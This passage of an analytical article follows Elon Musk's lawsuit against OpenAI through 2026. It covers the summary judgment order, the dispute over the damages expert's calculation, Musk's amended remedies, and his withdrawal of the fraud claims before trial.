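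OpenAI's account of October 2017 is also awkward for Musk's claim that Altman's cheerful reply of 21 September gave him the commitment he had demanded. If Zilis was still asking for a commitment on Musk's behalf two weeks later, he does not seem to have thought he already had it. However, this is OpenAI's own version of its conversations with Zilis, who later sued it alongside Musk.

OpenAI says that Musk also supported a for-profit plan in mid-January 2018. The founders were considering an initial coin offering, a public sale of new digital tokens, which they hoped would raise $10 billion. The offering would have required a for-profit subsidiary. By OpenAI's account, Musk agreed to the plan and told them they had solved their long-term funding problem, but withdrew his support by the end of the month.

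Musk received more information after he left. Altman sent him draft terms for OpenAI LP, the for-profit arm, on 31 August 2018, more than six months before it was announced. Musk did not reply. When Altman sent him the draft announcement in March 2019, he told Musk that "all investors are clear that they should never expect a profit".

Musk answered that these messages left out more than they disclosed. Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told him how high the cap on profits was, or had told him that OpenAI had moved almost all its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. Musk's point is fair, since a reader of Altman's email would not have guessed how much investors could collect before the nonprofit received the rest. But Musk knew that a for-profit arm existed, because in March 2019 he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in it. He did not object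 to it then, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any for-profit would have betrayed him.

### The hearing of 7 January 2026

Gonzalez Rogers heard both sides in Oakland for about 90 minutes. "This case is going to trial", she said, according to Newsday, and added that the outcome would depend partly on whether jurors believed the witnesses. *Musk lawsuit over OpenAI for-profit conversion can head to trial* (Scarcella, 2026) reports that she saw "plenty of evidence" that OpenAI's leaders had given assurances about the nonprofit structure. She did not rule formally that day.

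Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won't Shake Musk's Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026) reports that the judge told the lawyers a jury must decide whether Altman made a promise when OpenAI was founded. In her written order, she instead considered what Altman and Brockman said in late 2017 and early 2018.

She also indicated that jurors would probably decide first whether Musk had sued in time. The three-year limit runs from when he discovered the alleged fraud or should have discovered it. Newsday described the question as when the alleged deceit occurred, which cannot be right, because the alleged lies dated from 2017 and Musk would have lost on that test without a trial.

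### The order of 15 January

Gonzalez Rogers denied OpenAI's motion on all four claims. In the order, which FindLaw reproduces, she dealt with the fraud claim in four steps.

The judge again applied the rule that someone who makes a promise without intending to keep it misstates a fact. She found that the assurances about "the existence and maintenance of the non-profit structure" could amount to a misrepresentation. OpenAI had objected that they came after Musk had given most of his money. She replied that the timing affected how much he could recover and whether he had sued in time, but that the statements could still be fraudulent.

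On intent, the judge wrote that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive". She quoted him there as saying that he could not claim to be committed because it would be "a lie". She left out his condition, that it would be a lie if they were starting a B-corp three months later, although she had quoted it earlier in the order. Her wording favours Musk, as the rules for summary judgment require. She cited no comparable private statement by Altman, so she left open how a jury could conclude that he too had meant to deceive.

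**Reliance.** Musk had testified that he felt he was being tricked and had begun to suspect that the real aim was a "closed-source maximum-profit entity". Gonzalez Rogers held that this did not conclusively prove he knew he could not trust the assurances. He had also testified that he agreed to keep funding OpenAI once he understood that its mission as a nonprofit, open-source company would continue. He went on to pay "millions of dollars". She did not mention at this point that the money was for rent, which a jury might have considered weaker evidence of trust than a new cash donation.

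OpenAI argued that Musk had sued too late. Musk said that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he discovered the full extent of the fraud only in 2023. The judge found that these were "competing narratives" that a jury had to resolve. She quoted an earlier decision under which a party seeking to win on this point before trial has an "extremely difficult burden".

The judge considered only the two dates that OpenAI had proposed, 2017 and 2019. In her account of Microsoft elsewhere in the order, she noted that Musk wrote publicly in September 2020 that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft". That remark, made eleven months before the August 2021 cut-off, suggests that he no longer believed the nonprofit was keeping its promises.

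Her reasons on the other claims were mostly legal. She held that Musk could sue over a charitable trust because California courts had let donors enforce the terms of their gifts, and because current trust law recognises the interest of the person who creates a trust. She found that *Pinkert* did not help OpenAI because the donor in that case was complaining about his fund's fees, whereas Musk was suing the charity that finally received the money for breaking the terms of the gift. She left for trial whether Musk had attached terms requiring OpenAI to stay open source and remain a nonprofit. In two sentences, she let the constructive fraud claim proceed because the trust claim had survived.

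At the hearing, Musk told the judge that his unjust enrichment claim rested on an implied agreement with OpenAI, not on fraud. This answered OpenAI's objection that he was suing twice for the same conduct. The rule about expecting payment did not apply because it concerns services. Relying on an implied agreement shortened the claim's time limit from three years to two. It also made the fraud allegations, which had helped to support the claim in May 2025, unnecessary to it.

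Musk conceded that his claim against Microsoft for interfering with a contract had ended when he dropped his implied contract claim. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed his unjust enrichment claim against Microsoft because the company had received nothing directly from him. She kept the aiding and abetting claim for trial, citing Scott's email about the donors among other evidence.

In May 2025 the judge had assumed that Musk's allegations were true when she let the fraud claims proceed. This time he had to produce evidence, and she found enough for a reasonable jury to decide in his favour. So no judge had found the claims baseless when he dropped them in April. But she had not found that Brockman lied or that Musk believed him. At trial, jurors could hear Brockman explain the notes, accept OpenAI's interpretation of them and doubt Musk's account of his own suspicions. OpenAI could defeat the claim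 by winning on any one element or by showing that Musk had sued too late.

Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff overstated the order when he told Bloomberg that it confirmed "substantial evidence" of "knowingly false assurances" (*OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, 2026). OpenAI repeated that the lawsuit was baseless and part of a pattern of harassment. On 20 January, Mike Swift wrote in *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk* (2026) that Brockman's notes and his testimony about them were likely to be a major problem for the defendants.

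The judge moved the planned start of the trial from 30 March to late April. The day after her order, Musk told the court how much money he wanted.

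## The fight over what Musk could recover, January to mid-April 2026

On 16 January 2026, Musk set out what he wanted if he won in a notice of remedies, as Gonzalez Rogers had told him to do. He asked for between $79 billion and $134 billion. The lower total combines $65.50 billion from OpenAI with $13.30 billion from Microsoft, and the higher one $109.43 billion with $25.06 billion, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *The Trial of the Century* (2026). He also asked for punitive damages, an additional payment meant to punish the defendant, and said he planned to ask the judge for an injunction after the trial. He gave no figure for Altman or Brockman personally.

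Musk's own losses were too small to justify these sums. He had given OpenAI about $38 million, and most of what he paid after the alleged lies of September 2017 appears to have been rent. He instead asked for disgorgement, an order to hand over gains made through a wrong, whatever the victim lost. He compared himself with an early investor in a start-up, whose gains can be "many orders of magnitude greater" than the original stake, Business Recorder reported. Unlike an investor with shares, a donor to a charity owns no part of it, but disgorgement does not depend on ownership. Musk had to show that the defendants gained from a wrong, and how much of the gain came from it.

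Most of the money would have come from the OpenAI nonprofit. OpenAI (2026) pointed out in a filing of 10 April that the nonprofit was a defendant on all four remaining claims, and the only organisation Musk was suing for fraud, constructive fraud and breach of charitable trust. Musk argued that others had taken a charity's assets for private gain, and he was now asking for at least half of the charity's stake in the company for himself. The request made some sense for the fraud claims, since a person who wins a fraud case normally keeps the money. But it fit the charitable trust claim poorly, because the purpose of such a trust is to keep property devoted to charity.

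### Wazzan's calculation

The figures came from C. Paul Wazzan, an economist and venture capitalist who was Musk's only expert on damages. He started with the $500 billion at which investors valued OpenAI's for-profit company in autumn 2025, according to The Information's *What OpenAI Could Owe Elon Musk*. He multiplied that by the nonprofit's 26.2% share of the company, then credited Musk with 50% to 75% of the result.

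| Step | Musk credited with 50% | Musk credited with 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the for-profit company | $500 billion | $500 billion |
| Nonprofit's share (26.2%) | $131 billion | $131 billion |
| Part credited to Musk | $65.5 billion | $98.3 billion |
| Wazzan's own result | $65.50 billion | $109.43 billion |

The low result matches Wazzan's figure. The high result is about $11 billion below his, so at the top of his range he must have used a larger valuation (about $557 billion would produce his number) or a larger share. For Microsoft, he applied the same two percentages to its gains from investing in OpenAI. Judging from his results, he seems to have put those gains at roughly $102 billion to $128 billion.

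Even the low figure for OpenAI is more than 1,700 times what Musk gave, and it depends heavily on the last percentage. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Gonzalez Rogers listed the four factors Wazzan considered in setting that percentage: Musk's share of the donations before he left in 2018, the stake he would have held in a for-profit under a draft table of shareholdings from 2017, his current stake in xAI, and his non-monetary contributions, such as recruiting.

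OpenAI and Microsoft asked the judge to keep this part of the calculation out of the trial. They argued in OpenAI's *Defendants' Reply in Support of Motion to Exclude Opinions 3 Through 6* (2026) that nobody could check how the four factors became 50% to 75%. Wazzan had testified that he did not separate the value of Musk's money from that of his other help: "All of it is attributed to all of it. I haven't parsed it out." He also conceded that a textbook would not contain this step of his method.

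At least two of the factors look weak. Wazzan mentioned Musk's holdings in five companies but used only xAI, where his stake was largest. The 2017 table assumed that Musk would invest $100 million in a new company, so it partly reflected money he never invested.

A more serious fault was that Wazzan did not compare Musk's contributions with other people's. If Musk accounts for half to three-quarters of the nonprofit's value, at most half is left for Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, the other donors and all the researchers. Wazzan said "the other guys" would be in the part left over, but he had not worked out what any of them contributed. He credited Musk with recruiting the researcher Durk Kingma, then said at his deposition that he did not know who Kingma was. Musk's lawyers replied that comparing donations is "inherently comparative". That may be true of the money, but it does not address the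 non-monetary part of the range.

Wazzan also gave a single range for all the claims, which was a particular problem for fraud. The main assurances came after Musk had given most of his cash, and the judge had already said that this affected how much he could recover. A jury that found only fraud would have needed to know what OpenAI gained from the later payments, and Wazzan could not tell them. He had valued early donations more highly because they were seed funding, so by his own reasoning the payments made after the assurances were worth less than the rest.

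The defendants also objected that Wazzan double counted when calculating Microsoft's share. The OpenAI part of the calculation already covered the nonprofit's whole stake in the company. Wazzan then added 26.2% of Microsoft's gains, on the assumption that Microsoft's stake should also go back to the nonprofit.

### The hearing of 13 March and the ruling on Wazzan

Gonzalez Rogers went through these disputes at a four-hour pretrial conference on 13 March. She said jurors would understand that Wazzan was "pulling these numbers out of the air", according to The Information. When Musk's lawyer mentioned the estimate of 50% to 75%, she added, "or 2%". At 2%, the table's method gives $2.6 billion for OpenAI.

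She still indicated that he could testify. Local News Matters reported that she asked what qualified him to value a start-up in this industry and seemed persuaded when she heard that he had funded a number of companies over ten years. She also said that if she excluded him, "this trial is done, because they have no evidence of damages, right?", according to PYMNTS's *Musk's $134 Billion Claim in OpenAI Case Questioned by Judge*.

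Her written ruling followed on 25 March. She wrote that the issue was whether Wazzan's method was unreliable or lacked sufficient facts, not whether she agreed with him. She did not require an established formula, because start-ups are hard to value and Musk's claims were unusual. The defendants could argue to the jury that Wazzan had picked convenient factors. A damages expert may assume that the defendants are liable, and jurors may accept only part of his testimony. She left the question of double counting until after the trial, adding that Musk could not recover twice.

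The judge was generous to Musk on the comparison with other contributors. She held that the record contradicted OpenAI's objection, citing a few paragraphs of Wazzan's report, but did not discuss his testimony that he had never estimated anyone else's contribution. She also did not address OpenAI's comparison to an antitrust case against Apple, in which she had excluded an economist who "cherry-picked from a few data points".

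At the March hearing, the judge asked Musk's lawyer to confirm that the remedy he wanted was "identical in all four claims". He answered, "Correct, Your Honor," and did not disagree when she added, "So you're not seeking any other kind of remedy", according to OpenAI's April filing, which quotes the transcript. To win on fraud, Musk had to prove what Altman or Brockman intended in 2017. Unjust enrichment did not require that proof and, by his lawyer's account, could bring him the same remedy.

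Punitive damages were the possible exception, since Musk had sought them for fraud but not for unjust enrichment. At the hearing, the judge said she would probably not allow them and that the jury's finding on the amount of any award would probably be only advisory, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's Ketamine Use Can't Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial*. About a month before the trial, she ruled them out, which removed the fraud claims' one clear financial advantage. Daily Journal's *Musk can't seek punitive damages in OpenAI fraud case, judge rules* explains that she classed his $134 billion claim as equitable, a type of claim for which judges traditionally decide the remedy.

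### The October 2025 recapitalization

The judge also had to decide how much jurors should hear about OpenAI's recapitalization. When Musk sought his preliminary injunction against an early version of it, he argued that OpenAI lacked proper approval from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Both oversee the OpenAI nonprofit, a Delaware corporation based in California.

In May 2025, OpenAI changed the plan, announcing that the nonprofit would continue to control the company and that the new public benefit corporation would have to consider both its mission and its shareholders' interests. Musk's lawyers called this a "cosmetic restructuring", according to Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit*. OpenAI disclosed the terms in September and completed the deal on 28 October. The nonprofit kept control and held 26.2% of the company, the figure Wazzan used.

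OpenAI says the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the restructuring for more than a year and approved it. California's attorney general signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and Delaware's sent a letter stating that she did not object. According to OpenAI, the negotiations led to changes in the structure, including terms that confirmed the nonprofit's control. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, an academic commentary from the University of Western Australia, accepts that the foundation controls the company "in form" but describes the result as a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder.

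Musk wanted to keep the officials' decisions from the jury. His lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, told the judge on 13 March that the attorneys general had "nothing to do with the issues in the case". He planned to mention the recapitalization without going into much detail. Gonzalez Rogers largely agreed. Her order of 25 March allowed OpenAI's witnesses to testify that the company had negotiated with the attorneys general, but barred them from telling jurors the outcome. Nobody from either office was going to testify, so Musk would have had no one to cross-examine. She also noted that California's memorandum disclaimed any effect on other cases.

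### The amended notice of 7 April

Thirteen days later, Musk asked the court to undo the recapitalization. Musk (2026), in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, described this as the most fundamental of five orders he would seek after the trial:

- an injunction holding the OpenAI nonprofit and its for-profit company to safe development, open research and broad public benefit, with the court keeping authority over any future product, fundraising or deal that affected those commitments;
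- the removal of Altman from the nonprofit's board, and of Altman and Brockman as officers of the for-profit company;
- the transfer to the nonprofit of the shares and other personal benefits that Altman and Brockman had gained from the for-profit business;
- the return to the nonprofit of everyone else's wrongful gains, including Microsoft's;
- the reversal of OpenAI's for-profit conversion, so that it would again operate as a charity.

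Musk wrote that he would not seek any remedy for his own benefit, and the judge later ordered him to confirm this in a sworn waiver, according to MLex's *Musk ordered by US judge to file pledge to not benefit* (2026). He had made a similar statement in the preceding weeks, after the judge questioned Wazzan's figures, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says He Won't Profit From OpenAI Lawsuit*. On the day of the amended notice, his lawyer Toberoff told the *Wall Street Journal* that Musk was "not seeking a single dollar for himself".

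The new request removed the contradiction in the January notice, in which Musk sought to take the charity's money in order to vindicate the charity. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI opposes Elon Musk's "amended" notice of remedies* (2026) observes that jurors would also probably find the new request more appealing than one that added to his wealth, since most would know he was the richest man in the world.

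Musk relied on a section of California's Corporations Code that lets a plaintiff with standing sue to "enjoin, correct, obtain damages for" or otherwise remedy a breach of charitable trust. To support removing Altman and Brockman, he cited two cases in which charities had lost their directors. He cited decisions about company mergers to show that a court could reverse a completed restructuring. In one, an appeals court upheld an order to unwind a merger even though the private lawsuit against it began four years after the deal closed.

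He still listed fraud among the findings that would justify these orders, but he based his argument almost entirely on charitable trust law. A lie told to one donor in 2017 might entitle that donor to his money back, but it is much harder to see why that lie alone would justify removing a company's leaders or supervising its future products.

Musk put no sum in the amended notice, and later press reports gave different figures. In mid-May, Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* still used $134 billion, the top of the January range, but with the nonprofit now as the recipient. The Decoder's *Musk updates OpenAI lawsuit to redirect potential $150B in damages* put the potential amount at more than $150 billion, and Reuters' *Elon Musk's court battle against OpenAI nears final stage* (2026) gave $150 billion. Other reports went as high as $180 billion.

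OpenAI's rising value probably explains the higher figures, although none of these reports shows a calculation. The Decoder gives a valuation of $852 billion in April. At that valuation, Wazzan's percentages would produce about $112 billion to $167 billion for OpenAI alone, so his method could yield $150 billion, or $180 billion with Microsoft's part added. The three figures are best read as estimates from different dates of what the same theory might be worth, rather than as three separate demands by Musk.

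### OpenAI's objections and Musk's answer

OpenAI called the amended notice a "legal ambush" in a filing late on Friday 10 April and asked the judge to bar all the new remedies. It argued that "there remains no case left to try", since Musk had abandoned the old remedy. Microsoft also opposed the change.

OpenAI's argument about surprise was partly right. Musk had written in January that he planned to seek an injunction, so OpenAI knew a request was coming. But when OpenAI then asked which orders he wanted, he refused to specify them, according to its filing. He promised that his proposed jury instructions would address remedies, but the only remedy they covered was disgorgement.

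OpenAI's strongest argument was about the recapitalization. Musk had not tried to stop the deal when he learned of its terms in September 2025, and he did not amend his complaint after it closed. His own expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, testified that his "concern is not this [2025] transaction itself" but earlier restructurings. Musk had also just persuaded the judge to exclude most of the evidence about the attorneys general, which OpenAI would need to defend the deal at trial. It would have been unfair to let him benefit from that ruling and then make the recapitalization the centre of the case.

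OpenAI's second objection was that Musk had no standing. It argued that recovering money for the nonprofit is the purpose of a derivative claim, and the judge had dismissed Musk's derivative claims in 2025. OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025) records that in April 2025 California's attorney general also denied Musk and Zilis's application for relator status, which would have let them sue over a charity on the state's behalf.

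This objection was weaker against the return of money than against the removal of Altman. Gonzalez Rogers had already held that Musk, as a donor, could sue in his own right over a charitable trust. If he proved such a trust, returning the money to its charitable purpose would be a more natural remedy than paying him. That reasoning supports recovering gains connected with his own gifts, but it is much harder to apply to every gain from OpenAI's commercial business. The Corporations Code section he cited did not settle the matter, because it helps only a plaintiff who already has standing.

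OpenAI argued that under California law, only another director, a minimum number of the charity's members, or the attorney general can sue to remove a director. Musk was none of these, and the attorney general had brought both of the removal cases Musk cited. OpenAI also objected that the injunction he wanted would make a federal court supervise its business indefinitely and displace the officials who already oversaw the charity.

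OpenAI pointed out that Wazzan had studied the wrong gains for Musk's new request. When asked how much of the OpenAI gain he had calculated belonged to the nonprofit, Wazzan had answered, "All of it." He had not analysed what Altman, Brockman or any other OpenAI defendant had gained. Musk now wanted the money to go to the nonprofit, which would have been paying itself. Wazzan's estimate of $65 billion to $109 billion was therefore of little use to Musk. Only the Microsoft part of the calculation, $13 billion to $25 billion, was money that another party could pay to the nonprofit.

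Musk answered over the weekend that restoring the charity to its "rightful role" and protecting its governance were "not novel requests in this case", and that repeating them was "not prejudicial to anyone", according to *Musk, OpenAI battle over remedy claims in forthcoming US trial* (Swift, 2026). He had a point about the general aim, which he had also pursued in his first lawsuit and in his request for a preliminary injunction. But having pursued it for a long time was not evidence of what Altman and Brockman had gained, and OpenAI said he had never asked for their removal before 7 April.

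## The withdrawal of the fraud claims, 17 to 24 April 2026

On 17 April, ten days before jury selection, Gonzalez Rogers criticised both sides for their "constantly shifting" positions and doubted whether she had the authority to grant what Musk now wanted (Atkins, *'Constantly Shifting': Judge Rips Musk, OpenAI As Trial Nears*, 2026). Over the following week, Musk promised to take no award from the trial and gave up both fraud claims.

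### From proposal to order

Musk first suggested dropping the claims in his proposed jury instructions, the explanations of the law he wanted the judge to read to the jurors, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI* (2026). The blog does not date the proposal, but Musk very likely made it after 10 April. In his amended notice of 7 April, he still placed fraud, along with the two claims he later kept, "at the heart of this case". He also promised to revise his jury instructions to match his new remedies, and OpenAI complained on 10 April that he had not yet done so.

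Musk confirmed his decision to drop both fraud claims in one of two filings covered by MLex's *Musk pledges no direct financial benefit in US OpenAI case* (2026). MLex published its summary before 8 a.m. California time on Tuesday 21 April, so he probably filed them on Monday or earlier. To answer the judge's concern that he would use the trial to enrich himself, he promised that no award would go to him, to xAI or to any fund he controlled. He preferred that any award go directly to the OpenAI nonprofit and "irrevocably" committed himself to that remedy "if it is available".

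This pledge was stricter than the one he had made two weeks earlier, which ruled out only remedies that would benefit him personally and so might have allowed an award to xAI or to a foundation of his own. But the new pledge covered only the claims "set for trial", so xAI might still profit from the competition claims, which the judge had put on hold. Musk also qualified the pledge with the words "if it is available". Gonzalez Rogers had just questioned her power to grant his remedies, and in the passage MLex quotes, Musk did not say who should receive the money if she could not award it to the nonprofit.

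At about the same time, Musk also asked the judge to have jurors consider whether the alleged breach of trust was a continuing violation (Swift, 2026, *Musk 'irrevocably' commits not to pocket OpenAI, Microsoft disgorgement billions*). He was evidently worried about the statute of limitations, since this doctrine sometimes lets a plaintiff sue over a wrong that began before the legal cut-off if it continued afterwards.

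OpenAI had no obvious reason to want the fraud claims kept in the case. Its lawyers instead complained in writing five days before the trial, which would be 22 April, that Musk "still refuses to state plainly what claims he will pursue" and what remedies he wanted. The quotation comes from The Slop's *Musk drops fraud claims days before OpenAI trial*, an article by a self-described AI newsroom, so it deserves some caution. If it is accurate, either OpenAI thought Musk's offer to drop the claims was still conditional, or it was objecting mainly to the remedies, which he had changed twice in two weeks.

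Gonzalez Rogers granted the request on Friday 24 April. The claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman remained and would go to a jury, whose verdict she was free to reject. The aiding and abetting claim against Microsoft also remained, because it concerned the alleged breach of trust rather than fraud.

### What the order decided

Stempel began that day's Reuters report by saying that a judge had "dismissed Elon Musk's fraud claims". Someone who read no further could easily conclude that the judge had found them too weak for trial. Three paragraphs later, Stempel explained that Musk had proposed the dismissal himself, and the headline on the version that The Slop lists as a source included the words "at his request". *2 Fraud Claims Dropped From Upcoming Musk-OpenAI Trial* (Mealey's, 2026) stated more clearly that the judge "allowed him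 to dismiss" the claims.

The judge did not rule on whether anyone had defrauded Musk. Her last ruling on that question was in January, when she found enough evidence for a jury to decide. Musk did not concede that Altman and Brockman had been honest. He continued to accuse them of betraying the promises on which they had raised money, and Stempel's article still said the case was about whether the defendants "conned him and the public".

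Formally, the judge dismissed the claims, because by April Musk could no longer drop them on his own. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a plaintiff abandon a lawsuit freely only until the defendant answers the complaint or asks for summary judgment. After that, the plaintiff needs either the agreement of all parties or a court order. Rule 41 covers whole lawsuits, however. The federal appeals court for California has held that a plaintiff who wants to drop only some claims should amend the complaint under Rule 15, which at this stage requires the judge's permission or the other side's written consent.

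The accounts by Stempel, by Mekelburg and Burnson, and by Mealey's do not specify which rule Gonzalez Rogers used or whether she dismissed the claims with prejudice, which would bar Musk from bringing them again. Under Rule 41, a dismissal at the plaintiff's request is without prejudice unless the judge orders otherwise, but that default may not apply here, since she may have used Rule 15 or added terms of her own. None of the three accounts mentions a condition. Musk filed his pledge alongside his agreement to drop the claims, but MLex presents it as an answer to the judge's separate worry about his enriching himself, rather than as a condition of the dismissal.

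The missing detail probably makes little practical difference, because Musk had much less time to sue again in April 2026 than when he withdrew his state lawsuit in June 2024. He sued again within eight weeks of that earlier withdrawal. By his own account he discovered the full extent of the fraud in 2023, so even if a court accepted that date, the three-year limit would run out during 2026. Withdrawing a claim without prejudice does not ordinarily extend that limit.

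### Musk's stated reason

Musk told the court that he wanted "to streamline the case for trial" by concentrating on the two claims that "relate most directly to Plaintiff's overriding goal". He described that goal as holding OpenAI to its charitable mission and obtaining the court orders needed to do so. According to Stempel, Musk wanted to keep jurors focused on whether OpenAI would benefit humanity or be a "wealth machine", a phrase Musk had also used in his notice of 7 April.

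The withdrawal simplified the jury's task. Fraud has five elements and constructive fraud has four, and jurors would have had to apply them separately to Altman, Brockman and the OpenAI nonprofit. Without the two claims, the judge could give shorter instructions and the lawyers could argue over a shorter verdict form.

The trial itself would not necessarily be much shorter. Jurors would still need to hear what Altman and Brockman told Musk in 2017 to decide whether his donations came with terms attached. They would also need to hear what Musk knew and when, because OpenAI argued that he had brought every claim too late. Most of the witnesses and emails would therefore be the same.

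Streamlining also doesn't explain the timing. Musk had known since January that all four claims were going to trial, and he was still relying on the fraud claims on 7 April. The main change in his case since January came that day, when he stopped asking for money for himself and began asking the court to restructure OpenAI. The second half of his stated reason, about the orders he wanted, therefore explains the withdrawal better than streamlining does.

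### Whether the claims were too hard to prove

Another possible explanation is that Musk's lawyers expected to lose on fraud. This is an inference from the evidence, since neither side is on record as giving it as the reason. OpenAI made a similar claim on 10 April, when it attributed the change of remedies to a recognition that Musk's claims were "neither plausible nor appealing". But OpenAI was Musk's opponent, and it was writing about the whole case before he withdrew the fraud claims.

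Musk's evidence of intent included Brockman's ambiguous notes but nothing comparable from Altman, the more prominent defendant. A plaintiff in California has to prove fraud only on the balance of probabilities, but Musk would still have had to persuade the jury of what Altman and Brockman had privately meant almost nine years earlier. If the jury had rejected so serious an accusation, it might also have become more sceptical of his other claims.

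However, worry about proving intent cannot explain why Musk's lawyers also dropped the constructive fraud claim, which he could have won without showing that anyone meant to deceive him.

Reliance is a better candidate because both claims required it. Musk had to show that he believed the assurances and acted on them, but he had testified that he already suspected a swindle in 2017. The Decoder also pointed out in April that early notes show him agreeing in 2017 to add a for-profit unit. A jury could reasonably have doubted that he would have stopped paying if Altman and Brockman had been more candid about wanting one.

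A simpler reason for dropping constructive fraud may be that by April it could add little to the charitable trust claim, on which it had depended entirely since January. If jurors found no trust, they would have had little basis for finding constructive fraud, and if they found a trust and a breach of it, Musk would already have won on his main claim.

### Musk's knowledge and the time limit

Whether Musk had sued in time also depended largely on what he knew in 2017 and 2018. The Slop's "kindest" interpretation of the withdrawal is that his lawyers doubted the fraud claims would survive the statute of limitations. It cites nobody for this, so it is best treated as a guess.

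If Musk's lawyers dropped the fraud claims because those were the most likely to be late, it is unclear why they kept the unjust enrichment claim. He had three years to sue for fraud but only two for unjust enrichment, as he had framed that claim. Dropping fraud also could not keep testimony about his suspicions from the jury, because OpenAI could use it to argue that the remaining claims were late.

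A narrower version of the explanation is more convincing. The alleged fraud took place when Altman and Brockman gave their assurances and Musk paid in response, mostly in 2017 and 2018, and nothing OpenAI did in 2023 could change those dates. But a breach of trust can last for years, so Musk could argue that OpenAI's later dealings with Microsoft were part of a breach that continued into the limitations period.

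That is the argument behind the continuing-violation instruction that Swift reported. Musk asked for the instruction at about the same time as he asked to drop the fraud claims, which suggests that his lawyers wanted the jury to focus on OpenAI's later conduct. The fraud claims would have drawn the jury's attention back to 2017 and to Musk's testimony that he had felt deceived even then. Musk did not publicly connect the two requests, so this is an inference from their timing.

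### Publicity

The Slop also suggests a "cynical" interpretation: that the two remaining claims gave Musk everything he wanted from a trial, including headlines, sworn testimony from his rivals, and pressure on OpenAI as it courted investors. OpenAI had made a similar accusation about his change of remedies, calling the notice of 7 April part of a "preplanned press attack". It noted that the *Wall Street Journal* quoted Musk's lawyer within minutes of the filing and that Musk then shared the article with more than 200 million followers.

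A desire for publicity would explain going to trial far better than it explains Musk's dropping the fraud claims. An accusation that Altman had lied to get Musk's money would have made better headlines than a dispute over the terms of a charitable gift, and OpenAI would have been under more pressure if a jury had to decide whether its chief executive was a fraudster. Musk did have something to gain from the attention, because he owned a competitor. Stempel reported that OpenAI was preparing for a possible stock market listing that could value it at $1 trillion.

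A more modest version of this theory does fit the facts. On 7 April Musk began presenting himself as the defender of a charity rather than as someone it had cheated. OpenAI called this an attempt to "recast his public narrative". The fraud claims were part of his earlier narrative.

### A personal claim with no personal award

The change in remedies is probably the main reason for the withdrawal. Fraud is a wrong to the person deceived, and in a joint filing earlier in 2026, before the March conference, Musk said that ordinary damages would not make up for "the distinct harm he suffered" when OpenAI used his donations without authorisation. By late April he had renounced any award for himself, so he was no longer seeking compensation for the personal harm behind his fraud claims.

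Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog, calls the withdrawal consistent with Musk's strategy of returning misused money to the nonprofit. The blog does not add that the OpenAI nonprofit was itself accused of fraud, which strengthens the point. If Musk had kept the claim, he would have asked jurors to find that the nonprofit had defrauded him, then asked the judge to give it the proceeds.

Dropping the fraud claims did not fully remove this awkwardness, because the nonprofit was a defendant on the charitable trust claim too. Musk could also have kept the fraud claim against only Altman and Brockman and asked that their gains go to the charity. He had promised in his state lawsuit to give away any damages, so he evidently saw no contradiction between suing over his own losses and donating the proceeds.

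But Musk was poorly prepared to seek money from Altman and Brockman. His expert, Wazzan, had not calculated what either man had gained, and OpenAI had already objected on that ground to Musk's plan to list them on the verdict form. The orders in his April notice that were aimed most directly at the two men would remove them from their posts and take their shares. These orders rested on the men's duties as leaders of a charity, so Musk could seek both through the trust claim without proving that they had lied to him.

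The fraud claims also offered no extra money, because Musk's lawyer had agreed to a single remedy for all four claims and the judge had ruled out punitive damages. Chat GPT Is Eating the World links that ruling to Musk's decision not to seek compensatory damages (payment for his own loss), without which he could not obtain punitive damages for fraud. Once he renounced any award for himself, he had even less chance of reviving his request for punitive damages.

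This explains why Musk could drop the claims without giving up any money better than it explains why he chose to. The fraud claims gave him another way to win if jurors found no charitable trust, and Gonzalez Rogers had once called the existence of one a toss-up. Jurors who decided that Musk attached no binding terms to his gifts could still have found that Altman or Brockman lied to him about keeping OpenAI a nonprofit.

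The fraud claims were of little use to Musk by then. He had given most of his cash before he received the main assurances, and Wazzan could not say what OpenAI had gained from the later payments. A verdict on fraud alone would also have given the judge little reason to remove OpenAI's leaders or undo the recapitalization, the remedies Musk now said he wanted most.

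## The claims that remained and who would decide them

After 24 April Musk still had three claims for the jury, although press reports usually counted two. Mekelburg and Burnson wrote that, of the original 26, the order left "just two claims", breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Those were the claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. The third was the aiding and abetting claim against Microsoft.

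Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* summarises the verdict form and lists the defendants to each claim. Musk accused Altman, Brockman and the OpenAI nonprofit of breaching a charitable trust. His unjust enrichment claim was against the same three and OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company that came out of the recapitalization. Microsoft faced only the aiding and abetting claim.

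### Breach of charitable trust

Giving money to a charity does not automatically create a trust. In her January order, which FindLaw reproduces, Gonzalez Rogers listed three requirements under California law: the donor must show an intention to create a trust, there must be property for the trust to hold, and the purpose must be charitable. Musk also had to prove that the defendants had breached the trust.

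The two sides disputed whether Musk had given OpenAI money for a particular purpose. Neither disputed that he had given it property or that his gifts were charitable. According to Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans*, the judge told jurors that a gift to a charity can create a trust if it is for specific purposes, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. She contrasted a gift to a hospital for research on a particular disease with a gift to the hospital generally. Musk argued that he had paid for the safe development of AI on an open-source basis, for the benefit of humanity and not for anyone's enrichment. OpenAI replied that he had given the money to support OpenAI generally.

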